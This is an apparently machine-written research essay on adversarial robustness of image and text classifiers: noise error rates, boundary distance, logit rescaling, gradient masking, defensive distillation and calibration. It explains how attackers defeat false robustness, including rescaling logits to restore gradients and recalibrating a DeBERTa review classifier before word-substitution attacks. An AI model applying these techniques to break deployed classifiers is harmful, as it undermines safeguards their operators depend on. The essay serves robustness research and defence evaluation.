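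## The rival view that errors in noise, not confidence, reveal vulnerability

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that wrong labels are what connect noise to adversarial examples. If a network mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, its decision boundary probably passes very close to the photograph, and an attacker can cross it with a tiny change. The argument does not depend on how confident the network was in its wrong answers.

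### From an error rate to a distance

The argument is exact for a linear model with two classes, whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance d from a clean image. We make copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and assume the noise never changes what the image shows.

Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, since moving parallel to it cannot change the label. Let w be the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, written as a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The distance a noisy copy moves along w is the sum of the n random numbers added to the pixel values, each multiplied by its entry in w. A weighted sum of independent bell-curve numbers also follows a bell curve. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of w, and since that sum is 1, the variance is σ². The movement towards the boundary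 therefore has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.

The model mislabels a copy when this movement exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, the noise error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%. (With more than two classes there are several flat boundaries, and their errors add up. If nine wrong classes shared a 1% error rate equally, each boundary would be about 30% farther away than the formula gives.)

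In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear model mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean image. An attacker who spread that distance evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each pixel value by about one of its 255 steps.

A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the clean image, 24 times the distance to the boundary. Each of the 3,072 pixel values adds σ² = 0.01 to the expected squared length of the noise, for a total of 30.72, and the square root of that is 5.54. If the image had only three pixel values, a typical copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

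The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Random noise is spread over all 3,072 directions and typically moves the image only 0.1 in any particular one, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to the boundary. The noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere, and in high dimensions almost all of that surface is close to any given equator. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface therefore has to pass close to the centre, where the clean photograph is.

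### Whether real boundaries are flat enough

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1, and compared its distance with the 2.33σ that the formula predicts. For most images the two were close, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula, with boundaries farther away than predicted.

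The plots show medians for groups of fifty images, so they don't reveal how far single images stray from the flat-boundary prediction. One ImageNet photograph of a panda suggests that some may stray a long way. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the poodle boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at just 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues don't give the indri rate, so the network may have made that many errors, or its boundary may bulge towards the panda at that point.

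Even slight curvature in the boundary can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose the boundary in the 1% example is still 0.23 from the photograph at its nearest point, but curves in every direction like a sphere of radius 66, twelve times the distance from the photograph to its noisy copies. At 5.54 to the side of the photograph, it has shifted by 0.23 from where a flat boundary would be. If it curves around the photograph, half of the noisy copies are errors instead of 1%, and if it curves away, about two in a million are.

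Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that for a flat boundary in d dimensions, random noise must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest change that causes an error before it causes one too. For CIFAR-10, that is 55 times as long. The figure of 24 in the example is lower because it requires only 1% of the noisy copies to be misclassified. For images of this size, their theorem covers curved boundaries only if the radius of curvature is more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. The √d rule can hold without this condition, and in their experiments it described real networks accurately.

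A likely reason the formula works better than expected is that the boundary curves toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, so much of the curvature can cancel out. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found both kinds at every boundary point. They also searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to an image, and found that the distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets that random noise would almost never hit.

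Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, yet Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the flat-boundary prediction worst. Both results can be right, because Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points close to the image, while the formula depends on where the boundary lies much farther out, among the noisy copies.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

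Ford and colleagues have a second argument that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that is also the main tool in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018). Let E be the set of all images that the network gets wrong, and suppose that a noisy copy lands in E with probability μ. Then for any distance ε,

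P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The two sides are equal when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Among error sets with the same error rate in noise, this shape puts the noisy copies farthest from the nearest error.

To turn this into a distance, let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. The left side is then one half, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε*/σ cannot be more than zero, and

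ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right side is the same as in the linear formula, but the distance now starts from a typical *noisy* image. If a network has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's architecture or training. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean photograph to an error. For example, a network that is right about every image within 5.71 of the photograph and wrong about every image beyond that would mislabel 1% of the noisy copies. A typical copy would be only 0.16 from an error, but the photograph would be 5.71 from one. So the measurements, not the theorem, support the claim about ordinary adversarial examples, which start from clean photographs.

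Ford and colleagues also checked how close networks come to this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy. On all five networks, the median distances to the errors PGD found were close to the maximum that the inequality allows. Such networks can resist attacks on noisy images much better only by making fewer errors in noise. To keep errors more than 0.5 from typical copies at σ = 0.1, a network must mislabel at most one copy in 3.5 million.

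The theorem about noise should not be extended to photographs in general, because real photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Several theorists have argued that similar geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for some kinds of data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated the strength of this effect on standard image benchmarks and concluded that it is not the main cause of classifiers' vulnerability on them.

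### Training on noise and training against attacks

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common source, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues compared adversarial training with *Gaussian-noise training*, which adds random noise to every training image at a strength chosen randomly each time, up to a fixed maximum. Both methods increased networks' tolerance to noise and the distance from images to the decision boundary, although noise training improved tolerance more and adversarial training increased the distance more.

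They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a collection of corrupted images. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the first two columns are averages over five strengths of corruption. Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Strongest contrast change | Strongest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 85.7 | 76.6 |
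| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 19.4 | 38.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 18.0 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training cut the network's errors on shot noise by more than half, even though the training included no random noise. This is good evidence that errors in noise are linked to adversarial vulnerability.

Training on noisy images still leaves many errors. A network trained and tested at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Much of the robustness to noise it learnt on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

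### Noise as a check on defences

Errors in noise are much easier to measure than robust accuracy, and uninformative gradients cannot distort the result. Ford and colleagues measured these errors for a group of published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. The defences processed each image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it, reducing its colour levels, removing noise, or randomly resizing and padding it. They had seemed to work because they left attackers without useful gradients. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a few minutes of testing could have cast doubt on them.

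In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed error in noise as a practical way to judge defences. It has a good record as a warning sign on this group of defences, but all of them were failures. The test also needs to pass defences that work, and one of the best known of those would have failed it.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise turned random pixels black or white, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Yet it resists small L∞ attacks, because the threshold in its first layer blocks small changes. Its errors in heavy noise therefore reveal little about what a small change can do. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case that breaks their assumption of linearity. That seems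 fair for black-and-white digits, but someone using the test has to know beforehand whether the assumption holds.

### Which noise, and in what file

The last two columns of the table show that robustness to attacks and to every kind of corruption is not a single quality. On the strongest contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and noise training lowered it to below 20%. The distance formula doesn't apply to contrast or fog, because neither scatters an image at random around the original. Across their 326 ImageNet models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions.

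*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traced the losses to the scale of the patterns that a network relies on. Gaussian noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so both kinds of training push a network towards broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and reduced contrast alter. When the added noise contained only the broadest patterns, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the networks trained in those ways. But scale isn't the whole explanation, because when a network was trained on random noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog, its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

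A network's measured accuracy in Gaussian noise can depend heavily on how the noisy images are stored. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise and tested it at the strongest level of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, without saving the images first, but 10% on the public ImageNet-C files, which are compressed JPEGs. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the network labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence after it.

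Averaged over all five strengths, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when Gaussian noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the compressed files. Most of the apparent tolerance to noise was therefore specific to one exact way of producing the noisy images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested the two versions separately for this reason and confirmed that compression matters. A noise error rate means little unless it is reported along with how the noisy images were stored, and a comparison between networks needs the same files for all of them.

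### Can noise find what an attacker finds?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw almost the opposite lesson from the same geometry. They prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε, a random change of length up to δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

When random changes to a CIFAR-10 image are up to ten times as long as the shortest attack, about one in ten million causes an error. A network can therefore appear stable in noise even though an attacker can fool it on nearly every image.

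To test this, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. A simple gradient attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images at several maximum lengths. At least one change caused an error on 0.17% of the images when changes were up to twice as long as the attack's, 2.6% at up to five times and 40.6% at up to ten times. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

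The two views conflict less than they seem to. Ford and colleagues raise the noise until 1% of noisy copies of an image are misclassified. If the boundary is flat, that noise is about 24 times as long as the attack on CIFAR-10, well beyond the range that Sutton and colleagues tried on that dataset. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be 167 times as long. The drawback of using so much noise is that one must infer a nearby boundary from errors very far from the image.

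The results should also surprise both sides, because real networks evidently make many more errors in noise than flat boundaries at the measured distances would allow. By the formula in the proof, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the attack's length should expose at most one image in 5,000, but they exposed two in five. The gradient attack may have missed shorter changes. If it overstated the typical distance by a factor of 1.6, that would explain the result at ten times the attack's length but not the result at five times, so some of the boundaries probably also curve around the image.

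Training experiments pose a harder problem for Ford and colleagues. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. They measured accuracy in noise only on images that a network classifies correctly when clean. The results below are for CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture, with each pixel value shifted at random by up to 0.08.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
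|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 97.9% | 46.3% |

Noise training removed more than half of the errors in noise but left the network defenceless against adversarial attack. This result is consistent with the distance formula. If every image had the average error rate, the formula would put the boundary 0.033 from each image before noise training and 0.062 after it. The usual L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 can make a change of length 1.74, so it may well still be able to cross the boundary on every image.

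The comparison with adversarial training is more damaging. By the same calculation, the adversarially trained network's boundary would be at 0.094, only 50% farther away than the noise-trained network's, yet it still classified almost half the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Training on Gaussian noise narrowed the gap in noise still further, to 96.2% against 97.9%, although Zhang and colleagues report that noise-based training brought almost no resistance to strong attacks in general. Averaging is part of the problem, because a few difficult images can cause most of a network's errors in noise and hide how far the boundary is from the rest. Another part, which Ford and colleagues had seen themselves, is that adversarially trained networks have more distant boundaries than their errors in noise imply. The noise error rate ranked these networks correctly but gave little idea of how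 much they differed.

Noise training might do better with more data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task to approximate training on unlimited images. After ordinary training, adversarial errors could be found almost everywhere, including on easy images. Restricting the attacker to realistic images removed 90% of these errors, and Gaussian-noise training removed about as many. The errors that remained after noise training were mostly on difficult images near the true dividing line between classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 have only 50,000 photographs to learn from, and their accuracy drops from 99.9% on noisy training images to 77.5% on noisy test images, which suggests that this is far too few.

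### What remains for confidence to add

For a linear model with a known error rate in noise, that rate and σ already determine the distance to the decision boundary, so confidence adds no information about it. Confidence on the clean image can also mislead. Ford and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that a network classified correctly with 99.9995% confidence, although an attack found an error only 0.12 away. The network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4% at that point and 99% after a further 0.07 in the same direction.

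The logits behind the confidence could still save a good deal of work. Errors are rare in mild noise. At a noise error rate of 1%, a batch of 100 noisy copies contains no error at all more than a third of the time. But every copy has a margin, and in a linear model with two classes the margins of the noisy copies follow a bell curve centred on the clean image's margin. The boundary distance is then

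d = σ × (clean margin) / (standard deviation of the noisy margins)

If the clean margin is 4.66 and the noisy margins have a standard deviation of 2 at σ = 0.1, then the boundary is 0.23 away. A few dozen noisy copies are enough to estimate this distance, even if none of them is misclassified. Doubling all the logits would make the network look more confident, but it would double both the margin and its standard deviation, so the distance would stay the same. The distance can therefore be estimated from how much the margin varies in noise relative to its size, but not from high confidence alone.

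Real networks depart from the linear formula, so overconfidence on noisy images could matter independently of the error rate. If it does, an overconfident network should be easier to fool than a less confident one with the same error rate on those images.

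## The objection that confidence can change while the decision boundary stays put

Two networks can make exactly the same errors on noisy images, differ widely in confidence, and still be equally easy to fool. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant can produce such a pair. The scaling changes the probabilities, but the largest logit is still the largest, so the prediction stays the same for every image, whether clean, noisy or attacked.

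### Rescaling a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier that separates cats from dogs. The logit for "dog" is always zero, so the margin is simply the size of the logit for "cat", which is 2 for a certain photograph of a cat. The weights have a norm (Euclidean length) of 4, which means that the logit falls by 4 for every unit of distance travelled straight towards the decision boundary. The confidence and the boundary distance are

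confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

distance = 2 / 4 = 0.5

Multiplying everything by five gives a logit of 10 and a weight norm of 20. The confidence rises to 0.99995, but the distance is 10/20, still 0.5. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the distance formula for linear models gives both versions an error rate of Φ(−0.5/0.25) = 2.3%, and both misclassify the same noisy copies.

The argument doesn't depend on linearity. As Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, rescaling any classifier leaves its decisions unchanged, and therefore its adversarial examples too. Their attack, FAB, which later became part of AutoAttack, takes advantage of this. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class c and another class l as flat, and estimates the Euclidean distance to it as

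d = |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖

A constant that multiplies all the logits appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Rescaling the logits does change calibration. Suppose every clean image in a test set has a margin of 2 and the original classifier labels 88% of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its logits by five leaves accuracy the same but raises confidence to almost 100%, making the classifier overconfident by 12 percentage points. Dividing the original logits by 100 makes it underconfident by about 38 points. The decision boundary is the same in all three cases, so raw overconfidence alone cannot determine how vulnerable a classifier is.

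Galloway and colleagues accepted a closely related point in 2018, when they dismissed defences that merely hide gradients because these do not meaningfully alter the decision boundary. Changing the scale of the logits doesn't alter it either. This shows that high confidence need not come with a boundary close to the images, but the two could still be linked in networks that people actually train. Training determines both the scale of the logits and the position of the boundary, and a procedure that inflates the logits might also tend to leave the boundary close to the images. We can only find out whether it does by measuring trained networks.

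### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

Rescaling cannot protect a network, but it can stop an attack from working. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where p_y is the probability of the true class. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this expression approaches zero. For the photograph of the cat, the gradient has a length of 0.48 with the original logits and 0.0009 with logits five times as large.

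PGD with an L∞ limit uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient does not hinder it unless the computer rounds that gradient to zero. Multiplying the original logits by nine raises the margin to 18, and p_y then differs from 1 by about 15 parts in a billion. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though the decision boundary is still 0.5 away.

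Croce and Hein's 2019 paper includes a real case, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss function intended as a defence. The limit on the adversarial perturbation was 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by one million | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by one million, larger steps | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | 0.3% |

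All four rows describe the same decision boundary. The network had almost no defence against adversarial examples from the start, and the first figure reflected only the attack's failure.

Real and false robustness can also occur in the same network. Another published CIFAR-10 defence had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 78.9% under PGD at every step size Croce and Hein tried. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.2%, about half the PGD figure but far above what an undefended network achieves.

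This can happen even when nobody intends a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers in the ordinary way to tell marked from blank bubbles on scanned ballots. Standard gradient attacks on three convolutional networks failed for some images even with no limit on the changes, although an attacker could then simply replace a blank bubble with a marked one. The attacks failed because the computed gradients had rounded to zero. Mahmood and colleagues got round this by attacking a ratio of logit differences instead of the usual loss. They had to adapt AutoAttack's version of this ratio because it requires at least three classes.

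Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail because of the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random positive number for each query. The varying scale distorts the scores that the Square attack relies on, so the attack keeps some useless changes and rejects some useful ones. This may well hinder an attacker who sees only the network's outputs, but it doesn't remove any adversarial examples.

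Temperature alone has a similarly large effect on *model inversion*, an attack that tries to reconstruct private training images from a network. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), raising the temperature of three defended networks from 4 to 35 increased the attack's success rate from 29% to 84%, while test accuracy stayed around 94%.

Networks with the most extreme confidence are the most likely to have gradients that round to zero, which makes them look robust to ordinary PGD. This biases a comparison that relies on PGD against the 2018 claim by Galloway and colleagues. Apparent resistance to PGD in overconfident networks is evidence against that claim only if an attack that is insensitive to scale gives the same result.

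### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known image defence to fail in this way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A first network is trained with its logits divided by a high temperature, such as 100. It then assigns probabilities to each training image, such as 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". A second network with the same architecture learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

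Papernot and colleagues reported that the attack's success rate on one of their networks fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to distillation, which had made the gradients used in the attack 10³⁰ times smaller.

The change of temperature after training explains much of this. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division stops. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits for an image added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. To a large extent, distillation had therefore multiplied the logits by a constant.

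Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by 100 again before computing the gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The distilled network then gave the wrong digit they had chosen for 96.4% of images, with 36 pixels changed on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary network, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled one, but it shows no sign that distillation still protected the network.

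Carlini and Wagner (2016) also tested distillation, using stronger attacks, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean change needed to reach the easiest wrong class was 1.7 for distilled networks and 1.36 for ordinary ones on MNIST, and 0.36 and 0.17 respectively on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. They are right about security, since 0.36 is well within the usual limit of 0.5, but distillation did double the distance on CIFAR-10. It trains a new network, so it can move the boundary as well as change the scale.

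Rounding may not be the whole explanation either. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) concedes that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a revised version.

### Text classifiers that only seemed robust

Distillation changes both the scale of the logits and the decision boundary. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the scale in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then divided its logits by a temperature far below 1 to enlarge them. Average confidence on unaltered reviews rose from 97.1% to 99.98%, while accuracy stayed at 89.0%.

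They tested both versions with four attacks that alter words or characters. One of these, TextFooler, ranks the words in a review by their influence on the model's output and replaces influential ones with words of similar meaning until the label changes. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Original logits | Enlarged logits | Enlarged logits, attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
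| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

Rescaling appeared to triple the model's robustness to TextFooler. To undo this apparent gain, the attacker fits a temperature on labelled reviews, searches for adversarial examples on a copy of the model that uses that temperature, and submits them to the original. The examples also fool the original because both versions give every review the same label.

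Raina and colleagues also compared TextFooler's ranking of words by influence before and after rescaling, and found an average correlation of only 0.29. When nearly every probability is close to 100%, removing an important word barely changes the output, so the attack often starts with the wrong words.

The same illusion arose by accident in adversarial training. One method rescaled each update to the model's parameters to a fixed length, which pushed average confidence to 99.97%. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, but it dropped to 18.4% once the attacker recalibrated, so the large improvement suggested by the first figure was almost entirely false.

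Extreme *under*confidence can also hide errors. On a collection of news articles, shrinking the logits raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 31.6% to 59.2%. For image classifiers, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) exposed a defence's weakness by multiplying its logits by a constant, such as 10, before computing the gradients. An attacker may therefore have to try scaling the logits both up and down.

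Changing the temperature *during* training is different because it can alter the weights in ways that later rescaling can't undo. When Raina and colleagues trained their model at a temperature of 200, accuracy after recalibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. This gain seems real but modest. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) also reports strong robustness after training at high temperatures, but links it partly to small attack gradients. False robustness also produces small gradients, so success against PGD is not enough to show that the gain is real.

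### Overconfidence that appears only in noise

The best reply on behalf of Galloway and colleagues is that the objection covers only overconfidence that a single temperature can remove from every image. A network may be well calibrated on clean images and become overconfident only as noise grows. A temperature fitted on clean images would then be close to 1, so it would leave that overconfidence in place.

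The rescaled noise calibration error measures what remains. If z(x) stands for the logits of image x and y for its true label, the temperature fitted on clean images is the one that gives the true labels the highest total log-probability:

T* = argmin over T > 0 of −Σ log softmax(z(x)/T)_y

With noise η of standard deviation σ added to the test images, the measure is then

rescaled noise calibration error at σ = ECE of softmax(z(x + η)/T*)

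Multiplying all the logits by a constant a also multiplies the fitted temperature T* by a. The logits divided by the temperature are then az/(aT*) = z/T*, as before, so neither the probabilities nor this measure changes.

We can see what it captures by adding a third, steeper classifier to the linear example. Its logit on every clean image is also 2 in size and it also gets about 88% of them right, but its weight norm is 8, so its boundary is only 0.25 away from each clean image. Its confidence and calibration on clean images are the same as the original classifier's. The table shows the results for noise at σ = 0.25. All noisy copies are in a single group, so the ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

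| Classifier | Boundary distance | Accuracy in noise | Raw confidence in noise | T* | Confidence in noise after scaling | Rescaled noise calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 86.3% | 84.9% | 1 | 84.9% | 1.5 points |
| Logits times five | 0.5 | 86.3% | 98.3% | 5 | 84.9% | 1.5 points |
| Steeper | 0.25 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 1 | 84.1% | 8.1 points |

The classifier with enlarged logits looks the most vulnerable by raw overconfidence, with an excess of 12 points. After temperature scaling, only the steeper classifier stands out, which is the one that is easier to fool. Noise spreads its margins twice as widely, so the label flips on 16% of copies instead of 2.3%. But many copies end up with large margins, some on the wrong side of the boundary, so average confidence hardly falls while accuracy drops by 12 points.

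Some evidence suggests that real networks behave similarly. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperature scaling works less well when the test images differ from those used to fit the temperature. That finding concerns shifts in general, not just noise, but it fits the defenders' reply. A repaired version of the 2018 claim should therefore use the rescaled noise calibration error.

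### What the repaired measure could still miss

In the linear example, the error rate in noise identifies the steeper classifier as well as the rescaled error does. The rescaled error is therefore worth computing only if it helps predict vulnerability among networks with similar error rates in noise. It could, because it also reflects the spread of the margins, which the error rate largely doesn't capture.

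Some evidence from medical image models suggests that corruption can affect calibration and performance differently. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured how much corruption worsened each model's calibration and its ability to rank images by class. Across 43 combinations of model, dataset and test condition, the correlation between the two declines was 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. On images of skin lesions, two models still separated the classes well while their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.1. These results don't involve attacks, however, so the extra information in calibration may be unrelated to the distance to the decision boundary.

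A network can also have a low calibration error and still make many mistakes. One that gets 40% of noisy images wrong at a constant 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet it may be very easy to fool. A positive error doesn't always mean overconfidence, either. The original classifier's 1.5-point error comes entirely from *under*confidence, so anyone testing the claim should also report the signed gap.

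A fitted temperature can also worsen overconfidence on data it wasn't fitted to. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. ECE did not improve consistently, and confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases tested, because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which enlarged the logits. The test changed the dataset rather than adding noise, but the same could happen with noisy images. A network that is underconfident on clean images would get a temperature below 1, which could add to its overconfidence on noisy ones.

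The original objection also returns in a stronger form if the constant can vary from image to image. Dividing an image's logits by any positive number leaves its label unchanged, even if every image has a different number. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to improve calibration. They rank each image's confidence against those of a set of held-out images, and let q be the share of that set with confidence no higher than the image's own. The image's temperature is

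T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b

where a and b are positive constants fitted on the held-out set. Images with comparatively low confidence therefore get a higher temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues report better calibration than a single temperature provides, including on corrupted images, without changing any prediction.

Someone could similarly divide the steeper classifier's logits by a larger number whenever an image looks noisy. If this lowered average confidence on the noisy copies from 84% to 76%, the rescaled noise calibration error in the table would fall from 8.1 points to zero. Counting only the network's own logits would exclude this sort of processing, but a network could learn to shrink its logits on noisy images by itself. Either way, the boundary would still be 0.25 from every clean image.

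## Whether the images a model is overconfident about are the ones easily attacked

Images close to a network's decision boundary are easier to attack than those far from it. The simplest way to test whether overconfidence goes with vulnerability is to check whether a single network is most overconfident about the images that are easiest to attack. Qin and colleagues found this pattern in clean photographs. They had expected it because a network should be unsure about an image when a tiny change would alter its prediction, yet ordinary networks are often confident when they should be unsure.

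### Ten groups of images

Qin and colleagues used one ordinary network per dataset: a ResNet-29 for CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 (a similar benchmark with 100 classes) and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet. The networks' accuracies were 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%, respectively. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which they used to measure boundary distance, changed the predicted class of every test image. They then sorted the test images by this distance, divided them into ten equal groups, and computed each group's accuracy, average confidence and ECE.

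Accuracy and confidence rose with distance from the boundary, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, predictions were most overconfident for the images nearest the boundary, and the ECE of the farthest groups was close to zero. ImageNet followed the same trend, except that the tenth of images nearest the boundary was fairly well calibrated.

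Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have led to less overfitting. Another possibility is that these images are so close to the boundary that the network can't be very confident about them. The top two classes tie on the boundary, so neither can have a probability above 50%, and a network's overconfidence can't exceed its confidence.

### How much of the pattern is automatic

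Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. The CIFAR-10 network got 860 of its 10,000 test images wrong. If, hypothetically, 400 of these errors were in the nearest group of 1,000 images and two were in the farthest, overconfidence could be as high as 40 points in the nearest group but no higher than 0.2 points in the farthest. A group that a network classifies almost perfectly and with high confidence must have an ECE near zero, so part of the pattern follows from arithmetic when the errors are concentrated near the boundary.

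The network's errors tend to be concentrated among images near the decision boundary. Any change in the predicted class counts as a successful attack, so misclassified images also have a boundary distance, and many of them are easy to push into another class. A successful attack on a misclassified image may even correct the predicted label.

Logits that are too large everywhere can also make a model more overconfident on images near the boundary than on images far from it. Take a linear classifier with two classes and two groups of images, with margins of 0.5 and 4. If it is perfectly calibrated, confidence and accuracy are both 62% in the first group and 98% in the second. Tripling all the logits raises confidence to 82% and almost 100% without changing accuracy or any boundary distance. The classifier is now overconfident by about 20 points on the first group and about 2 points on the second,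 which is eight times as far from the boundary. Qin and colleagues sorted their images without temperature scaling, so some of the overconfidence they found near the boundary may have come from the overall scale of the logits.

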